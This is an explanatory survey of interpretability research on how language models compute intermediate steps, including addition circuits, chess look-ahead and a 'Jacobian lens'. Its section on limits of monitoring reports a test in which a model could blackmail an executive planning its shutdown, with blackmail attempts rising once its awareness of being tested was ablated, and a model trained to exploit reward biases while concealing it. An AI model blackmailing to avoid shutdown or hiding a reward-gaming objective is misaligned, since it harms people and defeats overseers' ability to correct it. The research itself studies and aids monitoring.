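Researchers evaluate circuits, features and alignment maps with different scores, which makes it hard to tell whether one explanation is better than another. Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging any of these explanations. The last column shows how each dimension could apply to the Dallas graph.

| Dimension | What it measures | Possible test of the Dallas graph |
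|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | Inhibit features with high and low scores and compare the effects |
| Completeness | How much of the behavior the explanation covers | Count how many prompts about other cities depend on a "state" feature |
| Stability | Whether the result survives changes that shouldn't matter | Retrain the transcoder with another random seed, or reword the prompt |
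| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary, sufficient and specific | Remove the "Texas" route, then keep only that route, and try unrelated prompts |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | See if people who have studied the graph predict the model's answers better |

Two of the scores for causal validity are

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without}}}{M_{\text{full}}}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{only}}}{M_{\text{full}}}$$

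where $M$ is the model's average performance when it runs in full, without the parts in question, or with only those parts active. They can come apart. If a two-step route and a shortcut could each produce "Austin" alone at full strength, the two-step route would have a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0, like the fifth leg of the table. A researcher who reported only one of these numbers would give a misleading picture.

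Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers first fix the behavior and the criteria for success, choose baselines such as random directions, repeat the method with different seeds and settings, and report results on all five dimensions, including failures. This would make it harder to present only the prompts that worked, or to reward an explanation for being persuasive when it isn't faithful. They acknowledge that running the full set of tests takes substantial resources, that the thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, and that other metrics might suit some cases better.

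The framework would help with only part of the problem that Méloux and colleagues found. All 85 XOR circuits are fully sufficient, but if two of them have no units in common, neither can be necessary. Testing for both sufficiency and necessity would therefore reveal the redundancy. These tests can't distinguish among the hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit, because the scores depend only on which parts the researcher keeps or removes, not on what the researcher says those parts compute. To decide between interpretations, a researcher needs inputs or interventions for which they predict different outputs.

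## Correct answers with no detectable intermediate step

Researchers can swap or remove an intermediate state only if they have some idea what to look for. For many correct answers, they look for the obvious intermediate and find no sign of it. Khandelwal and Pavlick measured how often this happens on tasks of the form $y = g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the first step and $g$ is the second. In one task, the model has to translate a word's antonym into Spanish, going from "bogus" to "authentic" to "auténtico". In another, it has to give the birth year of a film's director, going from *Cape Fear* to Martin Scorsese to 1942.

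### Two-step tasks with and without a visible middle

Two studies from 2024 had already looked for such intermediates. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* scored how strongly each layer favored the name of the unstated entity. To check the score, the study raised it, and in most of the middle and late layers this tended to make the model more likely to name the entity outright. Biran and colleagues found that models resolve the two steps in different layers and at different token positions. Both studies used prompts that spell out the steps, such as "The mother of the singer of" followed by a song title. Khandelwal and Pavlick instead gave the model ten solved examples, each with only an input and an answer, followed by a new input. They left the steps out to avoid pushing the model toward the two-step method.

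Their main model, Llama 3 3B, was far from reliable. Depending on the task, it failed 20–100% of the problems whose separate steps it could do. They therefore analyzed only cases in which it got the steps and the whole task right, and only the 12 tasks (out of 18) with at least ten such cases. For each case, they applied the logit lens at every layer and scored the intermediate $z$ by its best rank anywhere:

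$$\text{score}(z) = \max_{\ell,\,t}\ \frac{1}{\text{rank}_{\ell,t}(z)}$$

A score of 1 means that $z$ was the top word at some layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. A score below 0.1 means that $z$ never reached the top ten at any layer or position.

The readings showed an intermediate, such as the antonym, in nearly every case of the Spanish task, but almost never showed the director in the film task. Adding 10 and doubling gave a different pattern from adding 100 and doubling, even though the two tasks have the same structure. Across all tasks, 82% of cases scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate usually showed up clearly or hardly at all. Cases without a visible intermediate weren't concentrated in the tasks the model was bad at. A task's average score accounted for only about 22% of the variation in the model's accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$).

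To test whether the intermediates matter, Khandelwal and Pavlick patched states between tasks that share a first step. They took a state from a run that translates one word's antonym into German and put it into a run that translates another word's antonym into Spanish. If the state carries the first word's antonym, the model should move toward the Spanish translation of that antonym, which is the right answer in neither run. On average, their measure for this answer rose by 0.20, while the measure for the original answer fell by 0.95. The measure for the German answer also rose, by 0.24, so the state carried more than the antonym. In tasks about products and the companies that make them, the effects were smaller, and they were weakest where the readings had shown no intermediate.

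The film task could not be included in this check because no other task in the set starts by going from a film to its director. The logit lens is also a fairly poor test for directors because it scores single tokens. The researchers looked only for the first token of each name, such as "Martin", and a network could represent Scorsese without strongly favoring that token. They found broadly similar patterns with a version of Patchscopes, but it has the same limitation.

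### How a direct route can work

A model could get from a film to a birth year without representing the director if a fixed translation links the two. Let $e_x$ be the starting vector for the input and $u_y$ the row of the unembedding matrix for the answer. If one vector $\tau$ works for every example of the task,

$$u_{g(f(x))} \approx e_x + \tau$$

then the network only has to add $\tau$, whichever film it receives. Suppose two inputs start at (−1, 4) and (4, −1), and $\tau$ is (1, 1). Adding it gives (0, 5) and (5, 0). If those are also the rows for the two answers, each state scores 25 on its own answer and 0 on the other.

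Khandelwal and Pavlick fitted such a vector to 100 examples of each task and measured how well it predicted the direction of the answer in the remaining examples. The better the translation fitted, the weaker the intermediate was in the readings, with an $r^2$ of 0.65. The average across all the models they tested was 0.66. This is positive evidence for a direct route, which a failed search alone can't provide. But for Llama 3 3B the correlation covers only 12 tasks, and it dropped to 0.30 when Patchscopes supplied the scores. A good fit also doesn't prove that the network uses the translation. A fixed shift could plausibly map films from one period to roughly the right decade of birth, but getting 1942 instead of 1944 must require something more specific.

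That could be a memorized link, like the possible one between "webs" and "8". A unit in an MLP might respond to "Cape Fear" together with signs that the answer should be a year, and add the direction for "1942" to the residual stream. Storing many such links takes a lot of capacity because each one covers a single combination of input and question. Suppose a model knows 1,000 films by 200 directors and has to answer five questions about each film's director. Answering directly from the film requires 5,000 links. Going through the director requires only 2,000, of which 1,000 connect films to directors and 1,000 connect directors to facts. Staged computation therefore saves a lot of capacity when many questions share an intermediate, but very little when only one question uses it.

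### Addition in parallel parts

A search for an expected intermediate step can also fail because the model uses different steps. Students are usually taught to compute 36 + 59 by adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's calculation with an attribution graph and found two parallel routes. One route combines the rough magnitudes "something near 36" and "something near 60" to get "the sum is near 92". The other combines the last digits, "ends in 6" and "ends in 9", to get "the sum ends in 5". The model combines these two results to get 95.

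When the researchers then asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1, although the graph for that conversation contained the same features as before. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a different process. Its explanation is therefore poor evidence of which intermediate conclusions it formed.

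A search for a state that means "carry the 1" might well find nothing here, but "the sum ends in 5" can still reasonably be called an intermediate conclusion. It also appears outside arithmetic problems. For example, in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Claude has to predict the year, 1995. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is active there too, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which fits the new feature's meaning because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

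Other models add numbers in a form that looks even less like school arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activation for a number $a$ is close to

$$h_a = C\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \ldots\right]^\top$$

where $C$ is a table of fitted numbers and the period $T$ takes the values 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each period places the number on a circle, like a hand on a clock. To add two numbers, the network can add their angles on each circle:

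| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What the angle gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is about 95 |

The last row is only approximate because neighboring numbers are 3.6° apart on the largest circle, so an error of 6° would shift the result by more than 1.5. On the circle with period 10, neighbors are 36° apart, and the same error is too small to matter. This resembles how Claude handles rough size and last digit separately, though the studies used different models and methods.

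Patching supports the account. When Kantamneni and Tegmark restored a number in GPT-J with its actual activation, the score for the right answer rose by 8.34 points. When they used only their formula, it rose by 7.21. MLPs 14 to 18 mostly build the representation of the sum, and MLPs 19 to 27 mostly turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the network combines two angles, and the representation of the sum had less effect in Llama than in the other two models.

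Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same kind of circles for questions that don't look like sums. Asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It doesn't move around a circle of 12 months, even though its states for the months form one. When the researchers patched a state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the other direction, patching a state from a question about months into an addition prompt never made the model output a month, and it produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

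Much of the computation happens in 28 units of the MLP in layer 18, about 0.2% of its units. Removing them reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. The researchers could also change the answer by pushing the circles toward a different sum, but only at many times their natural strength. For that reason, Goodfire, the company where much of the team is based, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" in its account of the work, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*.

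The months example also clearly shows that a reasonable tool can miss an intermediate state. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to find the answer's position on the circle of months at the last token. The probes found nothing reliable before layers 22 to 25, but patching could already transfer the answer just after the MLP in layer 18. A researcher with only those probes might have concluded that the model had not worked anything out by that point, when it had already computed the intermediate result as the number 14.

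These states are readable to someone who knows what to look for. "Ends in 5" and "14" are easy to understand, and intervening on them changes answers as expected from their content. It seems right to count them as intermediate conclusions, even though no step of the method taught in school corresponds to an angle on a circle.

### Chess moves chosen in one pass

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that chooses a chess move in a single forward pass, a task that might seem to involve opaque, perception-like processing. The network comes from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which normally combines it with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. The study used the network without the search. It is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can change what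 it stores about one square.

In one of the puzzles Jenner and colleagues used, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White delivers checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its state at h4 should matter for choosing the knight move. They tested this by patching, which meant replacing the network's state at one square at a time with its state from a slightly altered board. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log odds of the right first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect from any other square, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged 0.55.

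They also found an attention head in layer 12 that moves information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting only that connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million attention weights, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions, but the puzzles were heavily selected. From 900,000 puzzles, the researchers kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves and found that the effects depend heavily on the type of position. Probes could find the opponent's replies, but patching a reply's own square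 had no significant direct effect. The network may not use this information, or it may use it in a way that patching one square at a time can't detect.

Cruz found signs that the network considers more than one line of play. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced largely separate pathways for different candidate moves in a newer Leela network. In a position with an immediate checkmate, the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8%, lower than the 35.8% it gave a pawn capture. Lin and colleagues traced this to too much weight on defensive concerns around one pawn.

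Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a more general version of this failure. They adapted the logit lens to the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied and found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favored the right move but the final output did not. Look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles, since patching, ablation and probes gave much the same patterns as before, but the late layers increasingly favored safe play. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. A network can thus give the wrong answer even when it computes the right intermediate steps and they influence its output.

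These intermediate states were unusually easy to find in chess because the puzzles come with the best sequence of moves, and researchers can use the board to work out where to look for each move. They have no such guide when the question is about a film's director.

### From "not detected" to "not there"

The case for direct computation often relies on an argument like this:

1. A tool looked for an intermediate state and found nothing.
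2. If the model had formed that state, the tool would have found it.
3. So the model did not form that state.
4. So it computed the answer directly.

The second step is the weak premise. Let $p$ be the probability, before any reading, that the model forms the state, and $s$ the probability that the tool detects it if it is there. If the tool never gives false alarms, then after a failed search

$$P(\text{state present}) = \frac{p\,(1-s)}{p\,(1-s) + (1-p)}$$

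If $p$ is 0.5, a failed search lowers the probability to about 9% with a tool that detects 90% of such states, but only to about 41% with one that detects 30%. Nobody knows the detection rate $s$ for directors and the logit lens. Researchers could estimate it by asking questions the model can hardly answer without the director, such as ones that pair the film with an obscure fact about that person, and counting how often the director's name appears in the readings.

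The fourth step doesn't follow from the third either. The model might have formed a different state from the one the researchers looked for. Llama's 14 is an example, and Khandelwal and Pavlick accept that models may solve some of their arithmetic tasks with methods they didn't consider.

Using several tools helps most when they miss different things. The logit lens and the version of Patchscopes that Khandelwal and Pavlick used both test for the first token of a word, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Patching can work even when the state doesn't resemble a word. It needs only two prompts for which researchers can predict how the answer should change if the model uses the intermediate.

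The order in which information appears across layers is also good evidence of staged computation, but only if something that is neither input nor answer has an effect in between. Otherwise the model could be using a single fixed translation, which would also turn an input into an answer at some layer. When Llama answered questions about months, Feucht and colleagues could replace the starting month with nearly 100% success just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, success fell by about 80 percentage points, and replacing the result began to work. This shows where the model combined its inputs, even before anyone knew that the result was a number.

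Testing a model on combinations it has not seen can rule out memorized links. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect staged computation to generalize better to such combinations, but they did not test this. Success is more informative than failure, because a model can compute the intermediate correctly and still give the wrong answer. For instance, Llama often answers incorrectly when asked for the month twenty months after October. Across the month questions it got wrong, patching its state into an addition prompt still produced the right sum 63% of the time, so in those cases it had computed the sum but could not convert it to a month.

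For the film task, the fit with a translation makes a direct route plausible, but the evidence is too weak to show that the model never represents the director. A useful experiment would be to teach the model that a known director made an invented film, then ask for the director's birth year with the same kind of prompt. A correct answer would show that the model can use the director as an intermediate step, though it might still take a more direct route for *Cape Fear*.

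## Flexible inference and automatic processing in one model

Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* argues that the same piece of information can drive some of Claude's outputs through the J-space and others without it. For example, a model might represent a film's director clearly in one task but show no sign of that director in another.

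Anthropic's researchers took the idea from global workspace theory, an account of how information becomes conscious in the brain. As Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues explain in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the theory holds that specialized processes such as recognizing a face or parsing a sentence normally run on their own, outside awareness. Information becomes available for speech and reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many of these processes at once. Anthropic's researchers take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and their experiments can be understood without the comparison to the brain.

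If the J-space works like such a broadcast, Claude should need it to put information to a new use, but not for well-practiced tasks such as continuing a text. The researchers call these two kinds of processing flexible and automatic. They also suggest defining an automatic task for a language model as one that doesn't need the J-space, which could make the labels circular. They therefore chose tasks for their first two experiments where the distinction seemed clear.

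The model's weights give the broadcast idea some support. In the middle layers, MLPs amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions, and a small set of attention heads carries these vectors between token positions. The researchers switched off the 1% of middle-layer heads that do this best, then added a concept to Claude's activations and asked whether it noticed an implanted thought. Claude named the concept in 9% of trials, compared with 54% when the heads were working. Switching off these heads changed Claude's top prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text, compared with 2% for random heads.

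### Swapping the language of a passage

In the first experiment, researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a short passage whose language was obvious but never named. The model's task was to name the language, use it to answer another question, continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. For a Spanish passage, the researchers swapped the J-lens vectors for "Spanish" and "French" at the question's tokens.

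| Task | Usual answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (a French sentence interrupts the passage) | Yes | Yes |

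Across eight passages, answers to the first two kinds of task followed the swap on essentially every trial, while answers to the other two hardly changed. "Spanish" and the other language names appeared in the readings about equally often in all four, so "Spanish" was an idle state when Claude continued the passage. The last row of the table also supports this distinction. If Claude had found the French sentence by comparing it with the language named in the J-space, changing that language to French should have hidden the sentence, but Claude's answers hardly changed.

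The passage is still in Spanish after the swap, and attention can still bring in information from its words. Claude apparently uses that information to continue the text. When Claude has to name the language, the same information is available but doesn't outweigh the swapped state.

An internal state may still control which language a model writes in. Srivastav made Qwen 3.5-2B write Chinese by steering it along a direction built from average activations, and Claude may have a comparable state that the J-lens vector for "Spanish" doesn't capture. The sample was also small, at eight passages, though the contrast between the tasks was very large.

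### Line length with and without a question

In the second experiment, the information became readable only when the task required it. The researchers used eleven short passages whose lines all broke near a fixed width. For each passage, Claude had to continue the text with the same line breaks, say how long the lines were, or give the first letter of that number.

For one passage, the readings contained no numbers while Claude continued the text, although it broke its lines at about the right column. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared in the readings at 20 token positions and Claude answered "46". When they asked for the first letter of the length written as a word, numbers appeared at more positions and Claude answered "F", without writing a number. They then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. The answers changed to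 "65" (an exact match would have been 66) and "S", but the line breaks did not move.

The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence that line wrapping bypasses the J-space, because a J-lens swap should do almost nothing when neither vector is present. The case therefore rests mainly on the missing numbers, and it is weaker than the case for the Spanish passage, where the state was present and changing it had no effect.

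Grammar shows a similar pattern. Claude read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When the researchers asked for the next word, Claude gave a suitable one, "unacceptable", but no word for "adjective" appeared in the readings. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, such words appeared at three positions in the same passage. Dehaene and colleagues see this as information moving from automatic to accessible processing on demand. They compare Claude with people, for whom a visual illusion can affect what they say they see without affecting their hand movements.

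### Removing the strongest J-lens directions

Both experiments changed one concept at a time. To find out which abilities need the J-space in general, the researchers reused the ablation that had nearly eliminated correct answers to two-hop questions. It removes the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position but keeps those for the most likely next tokens. They tried three versions, each covering more layers than the last. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks and compared it with an unaltered Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

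| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even in the heaviest version | Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU), picking the odd one out, finding an answer in a given text, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable |
| Scores fell well below Haiku 4.5's | Decoding a Caesar cipher, completing analogies, summarizing, trivia questions, two-hop questions, translating, writing sonnets |
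| Much less loss with written steps than without | Math word problems (GSM8K), tested both ways |

Written steps probably help because they move intermediate results out of the activations and into the text. Suppose a problem requires computing 3 × 14 + 8. A model that must answer immediately has to hold 42 internally until it can add 8. If it first writes "3 × 14 = 42", later forward passes can read the 42 from the text, so each pass has less to compute.

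The other results don't divide neatly into reasoning and routine. MMLU and the trivia questions both test knowledge, but MMLU supplies the possible answers, while the trivia questions require the model to produce one. Part of the difference may come from the ablation. It spares the most likely next tokens, which should protect a one-letter answer but doesn't protect words the model has planned for later in a translation or a sonnet. Some of the losses in the second row might therefore come from damage to the model's planning of its output rather than to its inference.

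The ablation changed Claude's predictions on ordinary text much less than its answers to two-hop questions. The predictions that did change often depended on something Claude had to infer about the whole passage, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. Without the J-space vectors, Claude still produced a fluent but more generic continuation.

All this depends on the J-space, which never accounts for more than about 10% of the variance in activations. When the researchers built a direction for each concept by averaging activations, a median of only 6–7% of its variance lay in the J-space. They then asked Claude to think of an item in some category and name it. When they swapped only the J-space part of the item's direction for another item's, the new item reached Claude's top five answers in 59% of trials. When they swapped the rest of the direction instead, rescaled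 to the same size, it did so in 5%.

Variance is a poor guide to importance. Suppose the first number in an activation is always 10 or −10 and later layers ignore it, while the second is always 1 or −1 and determines the answer. The second number accounts for only about 1% of the variance. For the same reason, the 90% of variance outside the J-space doesn't have to be mostly hidden reasoning. Sparse autoencoder features outside the J-space mainly concern syntax and bookkeeping.

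### How a model counts characters

The J-lens cannot read automatic processing. Line wrapping is a good test of whether that makes the processing opaque, because its mechanism has been traced in a model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first released in October 2025, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The task is harder for a language model than for a person, who can see how much space is left. The model receives tokens with no indication of how many characters they contain. In the study's main example, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current one has reached 42, ending in "atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum", but with the space before it and the period after it, it needs ten characters and only eight remain. The model has to start a new line. If the text asks for element 50 instead, "tin" fits.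 The computation has four main steps:

1. **Count the characters in the line.** Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the count from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token. They then correct for tokens that are longer or shorter than average.
2. **Store the line width.** A similar process measures each completed line, and the model keeps the result at the line break that ends it.
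3. **Compare the two.** Other attention heads detect when the count is slightly below the width, which gives an estimate of the characters remaining.
4. **Check the next word.** Later layers compare this estimate with the length of the word the model is about to write, and favor a line break if the word doesn't fit.

The model stores counts from 1 to 150 along a curve that twists through six dimensions, whereas it might store "spider" along a single direction. Neighboring counts are close together on the curve, and distant ones point in different directions. This shape helps with the third step. Attention compares two positions by multiplying their activations by learned tables and taking a dot product. If each count were a distance along a single direction, the dot product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line of text.

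A circle, the simplest curve, shows how the comparison can work. Suppose each character moves the count 2° around the circle, and the line width sits on the same circle. A learned table can rotate the count by an angle $\delta$, and the match between count $i$ and width $k$ is then

$$\text{match}(i,k) = \cos\left(2^\circ k - 2^\circ i - \delta\right)$$

With $\delta = 16^\circ$, the match is greatest when exactly eight characters remain. For a width of 50, a count of 42 gives cos 0° = 1, while a count of 20 gives cos 44° ≈ 0.72. The same rotation works for any width that fits on the circle. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the real curves in this way. Before the rotation, the vectors for count and width had a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, and inside the head they lined up almost perfectly, with a small offset. A single head isn't enough, because the one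 they examined responds similarly when 5 and 17 characters remain. Several heads with different offsets together distinguish these cases.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count substantially hurt the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activations in those dimensions with their average for another count changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum".

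Studying the mechanism also led the researchers to a surprising failure. Some of the counting heads also respond to "@@", which marks a place in lists of code changes where a line count might need to restart. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of the pairs that seriously disrupted the prediction looked like code. The researchers compare this to illusions of length such as the Ponzo illusion, in which a usually helpful cue misleads. They also describe the early layers as perceiving the text, so this is perception-like processing that people can inspect in some detail.

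Automatic processing can therefore sometimes be inspected, though inspecting this example took a lot of work. The researchers first tried probes and patching and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. They learned what to look for from sparse features and an attribution graph. It also helped that they had a correct answer for every token, since a program can count characters exactly. A researcher studying an automatic judgment about someone's tone wouldn't have such answers. Even here, the account doesn't explain how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or deals with words made of several tokens.

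The two Anthropic studies also used different models, and nobody has shown that Sonnet 4.5 wraps lines the same way. Work on an open model makes it more plausible that the method is common. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* that Llama 3.1 8B also represents the character count as a helix. Removing the three dimensions that contain the helix made line breaks much less accurate, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

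They also found a limit to what the helix explains. Llama missed the correct width by 13.5 characters on average. Training it only to make the helix more regular, with no feedback on its line breaks, reduced the error to 7.3. But when they copied the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only to 12.9. Most of the improvement evidently came from changes outside those three dimensions. Researchers can thus understand a state and show that the model needs it, yet still miss much of what determines how well the model does the task.

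### What the Jacobian lens tends to miss

The count in Claude 3.5 Haiku can be read as early as the second layer, whereas the J-lens gives almost no coherent readings in the first third of the newer Claude models. An experiment without the lens suggests that the model itself does change at about that depth. The researchers replaced the starting vector for a country name with a mixture of two countries' vectors and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually with the mixture. From about layer 38 (on their scale from 0 to 100), it stayed close to one country or the other and switched abruptly between them. The early layers may therefore work differently from the later ones, but the count shows that they still hold readable information.

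Even in the middle layers, the J-lens can miss a state that has no single-token name. Qwen 3.6 27B has tokens for entire Chinese phrases, and in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda and two collaborators report that its J-lens readings often include phrases meaning "what does this mean" when a text is ambiguous. After the line "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, such phrases appeared first, followed by words for "song" and "poem". Steering the model away from these phrases made it less likely to recognize puns. For example, when told that a boiled egg every morning is hard to beat, the steered model praised the egg's nutritional value. The results are preliminary, but Nanda suspects that models with English vocabularies have similar states that the J-lens cannot name.

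The evidence is also weaker for numbers. Number words swapped poorly in Anthropic's test of one concept across several questions, possibly because the lens has the wrong directions for them. This also makes the line-wrapping result hard to interpret. The lens can read line lengths in some conditions, since "46" appeared and could be swapped when Claude had to report it. But no numbers appeared during wrapping, which could mean either that the count isn't broadcast or that the model broadcasts it in a form the lens can't read.

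A theory of what the lens selects gives a more general reason for such gaps. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, start from the fact that the lens averages a state's effects over later token positions and over many texts. For a direction $v$ of length 1, they show that the strength that remains after averaging is

$$\lVert J_\ell\, v \rVert = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

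Here $a(v)$ is the average size of the direction's effect on the final layer. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau(v)$ is the share of the effect that remains after averaging over later positions, and $\rho_c(v)$ is the share of that remainder left after also averaging over contexts. The lens therefore favors directions whose effects are large and similar across positions and contexts.

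Suppose direction A changes the output by 1 at each of the next four positions, while direction B changes it by 3, −3, 3 and −3. B's effect is three times as large as A's at every position, but it averages to 0 while A's averages to 1, so the lens would detect A but not B. Effects that change sign from one text to another cancel in the same way.

The theory fits both of Anthropic's experiments reasonably well, although Ostrow and colleagues don't apply it to them. The language of a passage stays the same from word to word, so the lens should easily find a state for it. A character count changes with every token, and its effect depends on the context. A count of 42 favors a line break if the width is 50 and the next word is long, but not if the width is 150. The lens could easily miss such a state even if it has a large effect on the output. But the theory can't explain away the main result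 for the Spanish passage, because the lens found the state and Claude continued the text without using it.

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on four open models, where J-lens directions had larger and more consistent effects than random ones. They also trained small transformers on sequences produced by three hidden variables. When the variables differed only in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every training run. The tests on open models used one dataset and one layer of each model. The mathematics applies to the lens's strongest directions, not to the J-space, which consists of combinations of word vectors.

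The theory also suggests how to build lenses that detect what the J-lens misses. Weighting the four positions in the example by 1, −1, 1 and −1 before averaging gives 0 for direction A and 3 for direction B. In the small transformers, a family of lenses based on this idea picked out variables that changed at different speeds. If these lenses also work in large models, they could reveal syntax and other information that changes from word to word.

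### Results on other models

The division between flexible and automatic processing has less outside support than the J-lens. Nanda's team built a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B from only 25 short texts and repeated several of Anthropic's experiments. Results were mixed on two-hop questions, rhymes and arithmetic, and swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model said it was thinking of. Instructions to hold a concept in mind were moderately successful at changing the readings. The middle layers formed a less distinct group than in Claude. The review reports no attempt to repeat the experiments on passage language or line length.

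*JLence*, code and results published on GitHub, includes a version of the language experiment on models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Most of Anthropic's other main findings held up, but this one didn't. Swapping Spanish for French changed the language the models named, but also made them continue the passage in fluent French. Ablation wasn't selective either. In Gemma 2 9B, removing 40 J-space directions reduced scores on multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, compared with 31.8% for 40 random directions.

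The explanation in *JLence* is that smaller models use the same concept directions for everything and selectivity appears only at larger scales. That is possible, but the Gemma experiment also used a cruder method, ablating one fixed set of directions instead of the most active ones at each position. For now, the evidence for the division comes from Claude models that outsiders can't examine directly. Running the original method on a large open model would help separate the effect of scale from that of method.

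Nanda's overall verdict is still very favorable. He considers the evidence overwhelming that Claude stores intermediate results in some space during a forward pass, and accepts that the J-lens finds this space better than the logit lens does. He is less sure about the detailed properties Anthropic attributes to the space, and has no strong opinion on whether it resembles a global workspace. He expects the J-lens to miss important things and produce many false positives. He thinks it is mainly useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behavior, which researchers then have to check by other means.

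### Limits on monitoring

In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Sonnet 4.5 reads emails that would let it blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. When the researchers removed the J-lens vectors for "fake", "fictional" and related words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13 in 180. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds, so recognizing the test seems to have been one reason for its good behavior, but not the only one. Nanda is cautious about this result because removing the vectors may only have stopped the model from writing words like "fake", and what a model has already written affects what it does next.

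The lens also showed signs of a hidden objective in a model that researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, and to conceal this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's readings at the start of the model's replies, even for unrelated questions such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in the lens's readings of a comparison model without the objective, or in the logit lens's readings of the trained model. Nanda finds this impressive as a source of hypotheses, but warns that such training can make a model represent its narrow subject all the time, which would make the objective easier to find than a naturally acquired one.

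Anthropic's researchers don't claim that watching the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned model. A harmful behavior that training has reinforced often enough might become automatic and leave no trace in the readings, and the lens might miss a plan whose key idea has no one-token name. The researchers can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, so an auditor who finds nothing suspicious has no general way to tell whether the relevant computation should have been visible there. They recommend using the lens alongside other methods, such as sparse autoencoders.

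## Written reasoning and computation between readable steps

A model can also write down its intermediate conclusions in a chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before its final answer. Every token of that reasoning becomes input to later forward passes. Writing out its reasoning helped Claude keep most of its score on math word problems when researchers ablated the J-space. But a written step, like a "spider" state in the middle layers, is only a candidate for what the answer rests on. The step is visible to any reader, but researchers still need to test whether the answer depends on it and changes to match its content.

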